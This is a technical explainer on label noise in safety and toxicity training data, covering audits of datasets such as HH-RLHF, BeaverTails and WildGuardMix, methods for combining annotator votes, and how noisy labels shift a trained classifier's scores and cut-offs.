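The last two columns show each row scaled up to its full total. Dividing them by 10,000 gives the estimated joint distribution of recorded and intended labels. In this example, 450 + 200 = 650 labels are wrong, or 6.5%. The same numbers give the transition matrix. Of the estimated 1,250 comments whose intended label is "unsafe", 450 were recorded as safe, a noise rate of 36%. For comments whose intended label is "safe", the rate is about 2%.

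Finally, the method flags the items whose guessed and recorded labels differ, here 360 + 120 = 480 comments. It can rank them by how far the recorded label's probability falls below that of the most probable other label. The developer can then remove the flagged comments, relabel them, or have people re-read them. A later section covers these options.

### When a flagged label is right

Northcutt and colleagues prove that confident learning finds all the wrong labels and no others if the classifier's own errors stay within certain limits. The proof also assumes that every item has one true label and that the chance of a mistake depends only on the item's true class, but safety labels can violate both assumptions. In tests on images, the researchers flipped labels at random in a way that met the second assumption, and the method found most of the errors but also flagged some correct labels.

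Annotators make more mistakes on hard texts than on easy ones, and so do classifiers. Suppose the comment "I know which school your daughter goes to", posted in an argument between strangers, is correctly labeled unsafe. It contains no violent word, so a classifier might give it a 0.05 probability of being unsafe, and confident learning would flag the label as an error. A correct "safe" label on "How to kill a Python process?" can also be flagged, because the word "kill" can lead the classifier to rate the question as unsafe. If the developer removes such items without reading them, the classifier is trained without the examples that would improve it most.

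The method also treats minority views as labeling errors. Suppose one annotator in ten considers a certain kind of joke about immigrants unsafe, and only one annotator labels each joke. The classifier learns the answer the other nine usually give, so the method can't distinguish the tenth annotator's labels from careless mistakes, even if that person would give the same answer every time.

Some labels are flagged because the classes overlap. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Northcutt and colleagues estimate that 645 images of missiles are labelled "projectile". A missile is a projectile, so these labels are imprecise rather than false. The same problem would arise in safety data if an insult also qualified as harassment but the policy allowed only one category.

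Confident learning also misses errors that annotators make consistently. If they label every polite refusal of a harmful request as unsafe, the classifier learns to assign those wrong labels a high probability.

### An automated audit of 11 sets of safety labels

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, used a related method to look for wrong labels in five safety datasets. They represented each text as a vector and compared its label with those of its nearest neighbours, without training a classifier. The method assumes that similar texts have the same intended label. It estimates the transition matrix, and hence the number of wrong labels, from how often neighbouring labels match. It then flags that many items, starting with those whose labels differ most from their neighbours'.

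The method flagged an average of 6.16% of labels across 11 label sets, seven of which are Civil Comments attributes. The share was 4.82% for toxicity in Civil Comments, 6.96% in BeaverTails, 4.46% in PKU-SafeRLHF (from the same group as BeaverTails) and 12.36% in Anthropic's Red-Team conversations. It was highest, at 15.11%, in the harmless portion of Anthropic's HH-RLHF. People did not check all of these flags.

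Some of the flagged labels do look wrong. One BeaverTails answer, "You cannot legally hack Amazon to get free books", had the label "unsafe". But many of the others may result from how Zhu and colleagues built their label sets:

- For Civil Comments, they counted a comment as toxic if at least 30% of its annotators did. A comment that three out of ten people found toxic therefore got the label "toxic", and a correction to "non-toxic" may only restore the majority's view.
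- In the Red-Team data, they split long conversations into single exchanges and gave each one the label of the whole. This is probably how "I just need help coming up with a plan", followed by an offer to help, came to be labelled harmful.
- The HH-RLHF annotators had chosen the less harmful of two conversations. Zhu and colleagues labelled the chosen one harmless and the other harmful, even if both were harmful. The estimated transition matrix implies that the resulting labels were no better than coin flips, which they attribute mainly to the splitting.

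The estimated noise rates are also hard to reconcile with the data. For toxicity, the matrix implies that 29.7% of non-toxic comments were labeled toxic. Those errors alone would make more than a quarter of the dataset "toxic", but the researchers report about ten harmless comments for every harmful one. Both figures could be right only if the noise rates were estimated on a much more balanced sample.

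To test whether the corrected labels were better, the researchers trained classifiers on both versions. On BeaverTails, BERT scored 88.4% when trained and tested on the original labels and 92.1% when trained and tested on the corrected ones. Most of that gain came from changing the test labels. On test items whose labels had not changed, BERT scored 91.6% after training on the original labels and 92.1% after training on the corrected ones. This comparison still favours the corrections somewhat, because it leaves out every item on which the algorithm and the annotators disagreed. The gain on HH-RLHF was much larger, from 48.0% to 63.2%, as one would expect because its original labels were close to random.

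### Relabelling WildGuardMix by hand

In Ferrao and colleagues' study of WildGuardMix, students labeled prompts without seeing the original labels, most of which came from GPT-4, and 72.5% of the students' labels matched the originals. To find difficult prompts, the researchers trained three small classifiers on a tenth of the English training data and selected prompts whose average predicted probability of harm was between 0.35 and 0.65.

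The students changed the dataset's label from safe to harmful on 15.2% of the prompts and from harmful to safe on 12.3%. They changed 18.7% of adversarial prompts, which hide or disguise what the user wants, from safe to harmful, compared with 7.0% of the others. Ferrao and colleagues think that such disguises fool automated labellers more than people. The instructions may also have contributed, since the students had to write a sentence describing the user's underlying goal as well as judge the harm. A student who has just described the goal behind a fictional story as "get instructions for making poison" is more likely to call the story harmful.

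Some evidence suggests that the students' labels are better, though it comes from a single comparison and the gain was small. When the researchers trained the same model on the same prompts with each set of labels, the average F1 on held-out data was 0.811 with the students' labels and 0.800 with the other set.

But the students also often disagreed with one another. On the 225 prompts that more than one of them labelled, their Cohen's kappa was 0.55. If safe and harmful labels were about equally common, that corresponds to roughly 78% agreement, not far above the students' 72.5% match with the original labels. On prompts this hard, replacing the original label with one student's label does little more than swap one opinion for another, and most of the 1,275 prompts had only one student's label. A more direct test would be to show a third group the policy and both labels, in random order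 and without their source, and ask which label fits the policy.

### Safer is not the same as safe

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) report far larger discrepancies in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*. They took 92,840 pairs of responses from PKU-SafeRLHF and the single-turn part of HH-RLHF. In each pair, annotators had preferred one response ("chosen") to the other ("rejected"). They used GPT-4o-mini to judge every response safe or unsafe against a policy on dangerous content, hate speech, sexual material and harassment. They kept only the pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one, which made up 11.8% of the total.

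In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of chosen responses were unsafe according to this judge. In HH-RLHF, 87.2% of rejected responses were safe. The paper describes these results as label noise and calls the PKU labels "effectively inverted". The published percentages allow a closer look, because they determine by subtraction how often each combination occurred:

| GPT-4o-mini's verdict on the pair | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
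|---|---|---|
| Chosen safe, rejected unsafe (kept) | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Both unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Both safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Chosen unsafe, rejected safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Only the last row contradicts the annotators' choice, if the choice was about safety. In the two middle rows, the judge gave both responses the same label, but one can still be safer or more helpful than the other. The original annotators compared two responses, while GPT-4o-mini judged whether each one was safe. So the new labels are better for a developer who needs examples of safe and unsafe responses, but they don't show that the original annotators were wrong in four cases out of five. PKU-SafeRLHF also has a separate safety label for each response, and Zhu and colleagues audited those labels.

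To measure GPT-4o-mini's own errors, two of the researchers labelled 200 responses without seeing the model's labels, and agreed on a final label where they differed. GPT-4o-mini matched 93% of these final labels. In 13 of its 14 errors, it had labelled an unsafe response safe. The 200 responses came from the models in the paper's experiments, so the error rate may be different on the older responses in the two datasets. The choice of judge also matters, since three other models matched between 82% and 91% of the same final labels.

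A hand audit of HH-RLHF gave a much higher estimate of harm than GPT-4o-mini's, which was that 6.6% of chosen responses were unsafe. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 responses that annotators had preferred as more harmless. They judged 43.7% harmful and 44.5% unhelpful, for example because the model had repeated the question or produced nonsense. The other 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model had declined or explained the problem.

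Much of this gap comes from the choice of sample. Chehbouni and colleagues read only the harmless portion of HH-RLHF, but about 73% of the dataset is ordinary requests for help, on subjects such as cooking. If the same proportion held in Kumar and colleagues' sample and none of those responses were unsafe, the 6.6% would correspond to about 24% of the harmless portion, still little more than half of what the human readers found. The rest of the gap could come from GPT-4o-mini's tendency to miss harm, a stricter human standard, or the longer conversations that only the hand audit included. Researchers would have to run both audits on the same responses to tell these explanations apart.

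## Combining several annotators' labels into one

Majority vote is still the usual way to turn several labels into one, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose every comment has an intended label, and each annotator gives that label 80% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of three is wrong only if at least two of them are wrong, which has probability

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

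The error rate therefore falls from 20% with one annotator to 10.4% with three. It is 5.8% with five and 2.0% with nine.

Majority voting only corrects mistakes that annotators make independently. Suppose 10% of comments contain a coded slur that no annotator knows, so every annotator mislabels them. On the rest, annotators make independent mistakes, and each annotator is right on 80% of all comments. A majority of three is then wrong on 13.1% of comments and a majority of five on 11.0%, and adding more annotators can't bring the error below 10%. Adding annotators can also increase the error. If each annotator has only a 40% chance of labelling a certain kind of comment correctly, the error on those comments rises from 60% with one annotator to 65% with three and 68% with five.

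### Estimating each annotator's error rates

Majority vote also gives a careless annotator as much influence as a careful one. A developer could instead weight votes by each annotator's accuracy, but the intended labels needed to measure accuracy directly are unknown. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced a method for estimating the accuracies and the labels together. The paper applied it to medical records, where an observation about a patient may be wrong and the true answer is unknown.

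Their model assumes that each item has one hidden true class, here the intended label y. Each annotator has a confusion matrix, a transition matrix for one person, which gives the probability that the annotator records each class when the true class is safe and when it is unsafe. With two classes, sensitivity and specificity determine the whole matrix. Sensitivity is the share of unsafe items that the annotator marks unsafe, and specificity is the share of safe items that the annotator marks safe. The model also assumes that, given the true class, annotators make mistakes independently of one another.

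The algorithm, expectation-maximisation, alternates between two steps. The M-step takes the current guesses about the labels and calculates every annotator's error rates from them. The E-step takes those error rates and uses Bayes' rule to recalculate the probability of each class k for each item:

P(y = k | votes) ∝ P(y = k) × ∏_j P(ỹ_j | y = k)

A common starting guess is the majority vote, and the steps repeat until the numbers stop changing.

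Suppose annotators A, B and C each labelled the same 100 comments. The table shows how many comments received each combination of votes (U for unsafe, S for safe).

| A | B | C | Comments | Majority vote | Probability of unsafe after one iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | U | U | 19 | unsafe | 0.999 |
| U | U | S | 10 | unsafe | 0.98 |
| U | S | U | 10 | unsafe | 0.98 |
| S | U | U | 1 | unsafe | **0.26** |
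| U | S | S | 1 | safe | **0.78** |
| S | U | S | 10 | safe | 0.02 |
| S | S | U | 10 | safe | 0.02 |
| S | S | S | 39 | safe | 0.002 |

The majority vote labels 40 comments unsafe and 60 safe. The M-step temporarily treats these labels as correct. Annotator A marked 39 of the 40 unsafe comments as unsafe and 59 of the 60 safe comments as safe, so A's sensitivity is 97.5% and specificity is 98.3%. B and C each marked 30 of the unsafe comments as unsafe and 50 of the safe comments as safe, so both have a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 83.3%.

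Now take the comment that only A marked unsafe. In the E-step, the two possible classes get these weights:

- unsafe: 0.40 × 0.975 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0244
- safe: 0.60 × 0.0167 × 0.833 × 0.833 = 0.0069

The probability that the comment is unsafe is 0.0244 / (0.0244 + 0.0069) = 0.78, so A's vote outweighs the other two. A's vote also prevails on the comment that only B and C marked unsafe, which is estimated to be probably safe. In the next M-step, A's estimated sensitivity rises to 98.1%, while B's and C's fall to 72.9%, which gives A's votes even more weight.

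The reason is how often the three agree. A agreed with B on 78 comments and with C on 78, but B and C agreed on only 60. If mistakes are independent, the best explanation is that A is usually right and the other two make mistakes on different comments. But if B and C had been trained by the same supervisor and shared a misunderstanding, they would agree more often, and the algorithm could treat A as the unreliable one.

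The result can also depend on very few comments. A's estimated specificity is based on a single apparent false alarm. If A alone had flagged four comments instead of one, and all three annotators had agreed that three fewer were safe, the first iteration would have given those four a 47% probability of being unsafe and kept the majority's label. Estimates for annotators who label few items are therefore unreliable, and they become less reliable as the number of classes grows.

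### Item difficulty, spam and a classifier's vote

In the Dawid–Skene model, an annotator is as likely to get an obvious threat wrong as an ambiguous joke. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, which introduced a model called GLAD. Annotator j labels item i correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−α_j β_i))

where α_j is the annotator's skill and β_i is larger for easier items. An annotator with a skill of 2 is right 88% of the time when β is 1, but only 60% of the time when it is 0.2. A split vote can then mean that the comment was hard, and the annotators on the losing side lose less credit for it.

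In a simulation with 50 labellers and 1,000 images, half of them hard, GLAD inferred 4.5% of labels wrongly, compared with 8.4% for Dawid–Skene and 11.2% for majority vote. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad labellers as 25 to 1. This must be a mistake, because good labellers were right on 95% of hard images, so the majority vote of 48 of them would almost never be wrong. The reported errors fit the opposite ratio, with two good labellers and 48 who were right on 54% of hard images. GLAD therefore showed its advantage with a crowd in which nearly everyone was guessing on half the images. On 160 real photographs of smiles, which crowd workers sorted into genuine and merely polite, GLAD matched expert labels 78.1% of the time, compared with 71.9% for majority vote.

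GLAD can't represent a comment that competent annotators usually get wrong, as can happen with a coded slur, because its formula gives any annotator with positive skill a better-than-even chance of labeling each item correctly.

*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) presents another model, designed for crowd workers who click through the task to maximise their pay. In MACE, an annotator either gives an item's true label or "spams", drawing a label from a personal distribution that doesn't depend on the item. If 5% of comments are unsafe, someone who always clicks "safe" is right about 95% of the time, but MACE can give their "safe" votes almost no weight. MACE also has fewer parameters to estimate when there are many classes. For a policy with ten categories, it has 10 per annotator, compared with 90 for Dawid–Skene.

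All these models use only the annotators' votes, not the text. *CROWDLAB* (Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller, 2022) takes a weighted average of the votes and a classifier's prediction. As in confident learning, the prediction for each item comes from a classifier that did not train on it. The classifier's share of the total weight is largest when an item has only one or two labels and shrinks as more people vote.

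Goh and colleagues tested CROWDLAB on photographs of ten kinds of object. The 100 consensus labels with the lowest scores contained about 18 times as many errors as 100 random ones. The ratio was 13 for Dawid–Skene and 6 for simple agreement among annotators. It was 19 for the classifier's probability alone, so most of the benefit on this measure came from the classifier.

CROWDLAB may work less well on safety data, because its formula gives an annotator a positive weight only if they agree with other annotators more often than always guessing the most common class would be correct. Annotators easily met this condition on the photographs, which were spread across ten classes. The annotators from the previous section, who catch 90% of unsafe comments and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones, would not meet it if 5% of comments were unsafe. They would agree with one another 90% of the time, while always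 guessing "safe" would match about 94% of the majority labels. The published formula would give these competent annotators negative weights, so a developer would have to set a minimum weight or choose another baseline. Like confident learning, CROWDLAB also misses mistakes that annotators share, because its classifier learns from majority-vote labels.

### When two groups hold different views

Each of these models assumes that every item has one true label. To see what happens when that is false, suppose 80% of a site's annotators belong to one group and 20% to another. Out of 100 comments, both groups consider 20 unsafe and 60 safe. The remaining 20 are jokes about immigrants, which only the smaller group considers unsafe. Every annotator records their own group's view 95% of the time.

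If the Dawid–Skene model converges on the larger group's view as the truth, it estimates a specificity of 95% for members of that group. It estimates only 72.5% for members of the smaller group because it counts their labels on the jokes as mistakes, so they appear to wrongly flag more than a quarter of safe comments.

The Dawid–Skene model then reduces the smaller group's influence further than majority vote does. If five random annotators label one of the jokes, at least three come from the smaller group 5.8% of the time. If everybody records their group's view, majority vote then labels the joke unsafe. The Dawid–Skene model gives it only a 3% probability of being unsafe, because two votes from annotators it estimates to be reliable outweigh three from annotators it estimates to be unreliable. This is the right result if the site's policy permits the jokes and the smaller group misread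 it. If the site asked annotators for their own opinions, the model has discarded an opinion that one in five of them holds.

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) tested methods for combining labels on simulated annotators in *NUTMEG*. They split 150 annotators 80/20 into two groups, gave each of 500 items five labels, and varied how often the two groups' true labels differed. As the groups diverged, majority vote, Dawid–Skene and MACE kept recovering the larger group's labels but lost more and more of the smaller group's. Their model, NUTMEG, extends MACE by giving each item a separate true label for each group, and it recovered most of both groups' labels. Its estimates of how often each annotator spammed had a correlation of 0.81 with the true rates, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

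The simulation favoured NUTMEG because simulated annotators who weren't spamming always gave their group's view, which matches the model's assumption exactly. The model also needs enough labels from each group. Five labels per item were enough to recover the smaller group's view with 92% accuracy when that group made up 30% of annotators, but even 15 were not enough when it made up 10%.

Results on real data were mixed. Ivey and colleagues grouped annotators by demographics and trained classifiers on the labels that NUTMEG inferred. These classifiers predicted each group's judgements of politeness better than classifiers trained on other labels. The method made no significant difference for offensiveness, which is closer to what safety classifiers detect. This would be expected if demographics are weak predictors of how an individual labels, as Orlikowski and colleagues found. NUTMEG could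 use groups based on labelling behaviour instead, but Ivey and colleagues did not try that.

Researchers can also treat a difference between groups as something to remove. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Thekinen et al., 2021) compared native and non-native English speakers' labels on the same Wikipedia comments. Native speakers marked 16.9% of the comments as toxic, and non-native speakers marked 11.8%. The paper's model, GroupAnno, makes a first estimate of an annotator's sensitivity and specificity from their demographics, which helps when the annotator has labelled few comments. But it infers a single label per comment, so it corrects for the gap between the groups, whereas NUTMEG would preserve it. GroupAnno makes more sense if non-native speakers are missing insults because of the language, and NUTMEG makes more sense if they understand the comments but mind them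 less.

### Who is in the pool

In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) studied how these choices affect people who read a moderated site. They reused a dataset in which 16,221 US crowd workers gave 501,540 ratings of 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Workers rated each comment's toxicity from 0 to 4 and said whether a site should remove it.

The researchers then simulated moderation. In each run, they drew a pool of 20 people with a chosen demographic make-up. For each comment that anyone in the pool had rated, they picked one of those raters at random and removed the comment if that person had wanted it removed. They compared the average toxicity of the comments before and after removal, using each demographic group's ratings, and repeated the simulation 2,000 times for each make-up.

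When the annotator pool matched the US population, moderation reduced the toxicity that women perceived by 17.5% and the toxicity that men perceived by 14.9%. When the pool matched the gender, age and education of Reddit's moderators, who are mostly men, the reduction was smaller for women (12.1%) than for men (15.0%). Black users had the smallest reduction of any racial group with all four realistic pools, between 10.6% and 13.5%. The reduction for lesbian, gay and bisexual users was 9.3% to 11.4%, compared with 14% to 18% for everyone else.

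Collecting more votes per comment did not close these gaps. The table shows the reduction for the first group minus the reduction for the second, in percentage points, as the first group grows from 10% to 90% of the pool.

| Rule for removing a comment | Women − men | LGB − non-LGB | Black − White |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | −3.7 to +8.3 | −5.9 to +4.8 | −5.4 to +6.0 |
| Majority of 5 | −3.0 to +8.1 | −5.9 to +2.9 | −5.7 to +4.8 |
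| Majority of 20 | −2.2 to +7.1 | −5.1 to +1.4 | −5.1 to +3.3 |
| Any one of 5 | −11.9 to +21.1 | −13.8 to +18.6 | −11.7 to +20.5 |

In this simulation, collecting twenty votes instead of one from a pool that was 10% Black left the gap in outcomes between Black and White users almost unchanged, just as extra votes don't remove a mistake that annotators share. Under the majority-of-five rule, Black users reached parity with White users only when the pool was about 60% Black, and LGB users reached parity when it was about 70% LGB. A pool that mirrors the population was therefore not enough to equalise outcomes.

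The size of these gaps is uncertain. Each comment had only about five ratings, so a small group's average rating of a comment often comes from one person, possibly the same person whose removal decision the simulation used. Part of the apparent benefit of having group members in the pool could then come from individuals agreeing with themselves. A cleaner test would take the removal decision and the toxicity rating from different members of the group. The rules with several reviewers also rely on a model's predictions of how people would have voted on comments they never saw.

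The paper's regressions suggest another partial explanation. Black and LGB respondents' demand for removal increased less with their own toxicity ratings than other respondents' did. So some of the toxicity that remains for these groups may be in comments they dislike but would not remove.

### Training on every vote also aggregates

A developer can train the classifier on every vote as a separate example, without combining the votes first. By the derivation in the first section, the best output is then the mean of the votes, which is 0.6 for the comment about who should be allowed to vote, so training itself combines them. If the site then removes everything that scores above 0.5, it is in effect following the majority vote. Keeping the whole distribution of votes as the target, which a later section covers, preserves more information only if the system uses the score for something other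 than that cut-off.

With averaging, an annotator who labels ten times as many comments as a colleague has ten times as much influence on the classifier, unless the developer reweights the examples.

Developers use pairwise comparisons, like those in HH-RLHF, to train a preference model, which gives each reply a score û. The standard version assumes that people prefer reply a to reply b with probability

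e^û(a) / (e^û(a) + e^û(b))

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that when annotators want different things, this model ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each reply by its average probability of beating the other replies. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, and a model flexible enough to give any reply any score. Training then adjusts the scores until each reply's predicted win rate matches its actual one, apart from the effect of a small penalty on large scores, so replies that win more often get higher scores.

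The Borda count can rank replies differently from a majority vote. Suppose a user asks how to pick a lock, and the possible replies are a refusal, instructions with a warning, and instructions without one. Sixty percent of annotators prefer them in that order. The other 40% like the instructions with a warning best and the refusal least. The refusal wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other two, so its Borda count is 0.6. The instructions with a warning beat the refusal 40% of the time and the instructions without a warning every time, so their Borda count is (0.4 + 1) / 2 = 0.7. The preference model therefore ranks the instructions with a warning first, although most annotators prefer the refusal. If the dataset did not include the third reply, the refusal would rank first.

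Annotators who know this can gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% rank the instructions with a warning last, that reply's Borda count falls to 0.4 and the refusal wins.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one response to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes and prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students. The preference model learns to favor responses that omit the grant, even if mentioning it hardly bothers most users and matters a great deal to a few. If users had given numerical ratings instead, a model trained to predict them with squared error would have learned the average benefit and could have favored responses that mention the grant. They prove that no method can always recover this average from comparisons alone.

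The same effect occurs when annotators follow different instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a preference model on HH-RLHF comparisons, half labelled for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, with nothing in the input to show which was which. They then tested it on pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, one safe and one harmful. It scored the harmful reply higher in 25.1% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons and 52.4% for one trained only on the helpfulness comparisons. They also trained a version that outputs a range of possible scores for each reply, and ranked replies by the bottom of that range, so that a reply favoured by only one set of instructions ranks low. This lowered the share of pairs in which the harmful reply came out ahead to 13.4%, while accuracy at picking the more helpful reply to harmless prompts fell only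 from 68.2% to 66.2%.

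## What label noise does to a trained classifier

Aggregation removes some wrong labels, but the rest go into the training set, and a classifier trained with cross-entropy fits them like any others. The damage depends on both how many labels are wrong and which items have them. A classifier can lose little accuracy when 20% of its labels are wrong at random, but if annotators usually mislabelled one kind of prompt, it can miss every prompt of that kind.

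### Symmetric, class-conditional and instance-dependent noise

Researchers classify label noise by what the chance of a wrong label depends on. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual definitions.

In symmetric noise, every label has the same chance of being wrong. At a noise rate of 10%, one unsafe item in ten gets the label "safe" and one safe item in ten gets the label "unsafe". Misclicks fit this model fairly well, because annotators are as likely to misclick on an unsafe item as on a safe one.

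In class-conditional noise, the chance of a wrong label depends on the intended label but not on anything else about the text. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, studied this model for two classes. It suits annotators who skim, since they overlook harm more often than they imagine it. If they miss 30% of unsafe items and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones, the transition matrix is:

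| Intended label | Recorded as safe | Recorded as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Unsafe | 0.30 | 0.70 |

In instance-dependent noise, the chance of a wrong label also varies with the text. Many annotators who would catch a plain request for poison instructions will miss the same request inside a short story. The students who relabelled WildGuardMix prompts for Ferrao and colleagues changed labels from safe to harmful more than twice as often for disguised prompts as for other prompts. A single miss rate for all unsafe prompts would hide that difference.

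Real annotation probably mixes all three. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) treats random slips as easy to fix and errors on difficult items as harder. In *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) concluded from a statistical test that noise in real-world data is unlikely to be class-conditional. Errors can also depend on who the annotator is, which the next section covers.

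Most experiments nevertheless use symmetric noise, which needs only a random number generator. In *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels*, Cordeiro and Carneiro (2020) describe it as the main baseline but say it is unlikely to be realistic. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) attributes such simplifications to researchers' poor understanding of how annotation errors arise.

### How missed harms move the cut-off

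Let u be the true probability that a text is unsafe, P(y = 1 | x), and let q be the probability that its recorded label is "unsafe", which is what cross-entropy training fits. Suppose annotators mislabel unsafe items with rate a and safe items with rate b. Putting these rates into the first section's formula for the recorded label gives

q = (1 − a)u + b(1 − u) = (1 − a − b)u + b

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves the general version, in which a and b can differ from text to text.

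With a = 0.30 and b = 0.05, the learned probability is 0.65u + 0.05. A site that blocks every text scoring above 0.5 then blocks only those with u above 0.45/0.65, or about 0.69. A text with a 60% chance of being unsafe scores 0.44 and gets through. A higher cut-off lets even more unsafe text through. Even a text that is certainly unsafe scores only 0.70, so a site that blocks above 0.8 would block nothing.

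A developer who knows a and b can correct this without retraining. As long as a + b is below 1, q rises with u, so the classifier still ranks texts in the right order. Lowering the cut-off to 0.65 × 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.375 then restores the intended rule. If a + b equals 1, every text scores b and the labels contain no information. If a + b is above 1, the classifier ranks texts in reverse order.

### Why random flips leave the ideal decision alone

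Under symmetric noise, a and b both equal some rate r, and the formula becomes

q = 0.5 + (1 − 2r)(u − 0.5)

If r is below 0.5, 1 − 2r is positive, so q is above 0.5 exactly when u is. The noise moves every score closer to 0.5 but never across it. The table compares the ideal scores under symmetric noise with those under the class-conditional noise from the example above.

| True probability of unsafe | Score with 20% symmetric noise | Score with 30% of harms missed and 5% false flags |
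|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Menon and colleagues show that a cut-off of 0.5 still gives the same decisions as it would with clean labels even if r varies between texts, so long as r stays below one half and a given text would be equally likely to get a wrong label whether it was safe or unsafe. No other cut-off does. With 20% symmetric noise, a filter that blocks only comments scoring above 0.9 blocks nothing, and one that sends every comment scoring above 0.2 to a human moderator sends nearly all of them.

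This result assumes an ideal classifier with unlimited data. With limited data, symmetric noise at rate r still does harm, because it multiplies the differences the classifier has to detect by 1 − 2r. The number of labels needed to detect a difference grows roughly with the inverse square of its size, so 20% noise requires about 2.8 times as many labels and 40% noise about 25 times as many.

Disguised prompts distort the classifier's ranking as well as its cut-off, because annotators miss more of the harmful ones. Suppose annotators miss 60% of poison requests written as fiction and never flag harmless fiction. With plainly worded prompts, they miss only 10% of the harmful ones and wrongly flag 5% of the harmless ones. A fictional request that is certainly harmful then scores 0.40, while a plain prompt with a 60% chance of being harmful scores 0.56. The classifier ranks the plain prompt higher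 even though it is less likely to be harmful, and no single cut-off can correct that.

Menon and colleagues prove that the ranking of texts is preserved if, roughly, wrong labels are most common on borderline texts and become rarer as texts get more clearly safe or unsafe. They consider this condition reasonable for human annotation, since people make more mistakes on harder items. The condition fails for disguised prompts, because annotators often mislabel them even though a reader who sees through the disguise has no doubt that the request is harmful.

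### Why one label per item is not enough

To choose a corrected cut-off, the developer has to estimate a and b. This is feasible under class-conditional noise because the same rates apply to every text. If the developer can find some texts that are certainly unsafe, the share labeled "safe" estimates a. Most existing methods therefore assume class-conditional noise, according to *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021).

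When the rates vary with the text, the miss rate on plain threats gives no information about the miss rate on disguised ones. Suppose 70% of prompts written as a villain's monologue have the label "unsafe". At least three explanations fit:

- All of them are unsafe, and annotators missed 30%.
- Seventy percent are unsafe, and annotators made no mistakes.
- Half are unsafe, and annotators caught all of those but wrongly flagged 40% of the rest.

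Labelling another million monologues once each would only measure the 70% more precisely, because we would still have one observed number and three unknowns (the share that is unsafe, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate).

Several labels per prompt can help. With three votes on each monologue, the developer can measure the shares that received zero, one, two and three "unsafe" votes. These four shares add up to one, so three of them are independent, which is enough to solve for three unknowns. Two votes give only two independent shares. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2023) gives the general rule of at least 2C − 1 labels per item for C classes. *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2023) also finds that the general case requires multiple labels per item. Civil Comments meets the two-class minimum of three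 labels, but the smaller BeaverTails release does not.

Even with three votes, the calculation relies on the Dawid–Skene model's assumption that annotators make mistakes independently, so it can't detect a disguise that fools all three. It also requires annotators to be right more often than wrong.

*Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) shows that, without some clean labels or strong assumptions about the data, no training method can guarantee a worst-case excess error better than proportional to the average noise rate. Ordinary training on the noisy labels already achieves the best possible guarantee. A developer who wants a better one needs trusted labels or a defensible assumption about where the errors fall.

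### Memorisation

The formulas above describe an ideal classifier. In a real dataset, most texts occur only once, so a large network can fit each recorded label separately. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed in 2017 that image networks could fit an entire training set no matter what share of its labels was wrong. Song and colleagues recount that these networks then generalised poorly to new images.

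Arpit and colleagues found in 2017 that neural networks learn simple patterns first. Correct labels usually follow such patterns, while random errors do not, so the network fits the errors later.

The cross-entropy loss helps explain why a classifier fits correct labels before wrong ones. For each example, the gradient with respect to the logit (the model's output before conversion to a probability) is equal in size to the gap between the predicted probability p and the recorded label. At the start of training, p is near 0.5 for every example, so the gradients are all about the same size, and the correct labels have more effect because they are more numerous and agree with each other. If 10% of labels are wrong and the model has come to give each item's intended label a probability of 0.95, the gradient has size 0.05 for a correctly labelled example and 0.95 for a mislabelled one, so the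 mislabelled examples supply about two-thirds of the total. A network with enough capacity to tell the texts apart then starts to fit the mislabelled examples individually.

The effect of label noise depends partly on training time. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes earlier work by Tänzer and colleagues, who saw the language model BERT go through three phases when they fine-tuned it on noisy data. It first fitted the main patterns, then settled, and only later memorised the wrong labels. A developer can stop training before the third phase, for instance when accuracy on a small set of trusted labels stops improving.

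Regularisation techniques, which discourage a model from fitting individual examples, also help. But when Song and colleagues used several common ones to train an image classifier on labels with 40% symmetric noise, it still did much worse than one trained on clean labels. For language models, a popular option is LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. Kim and colleagues (2024) found that LoRA and similar methods were generally more robust than full fine-tuning at noise rates of 20–60%, which they attribute to these methods' smaller capacity to memorise.

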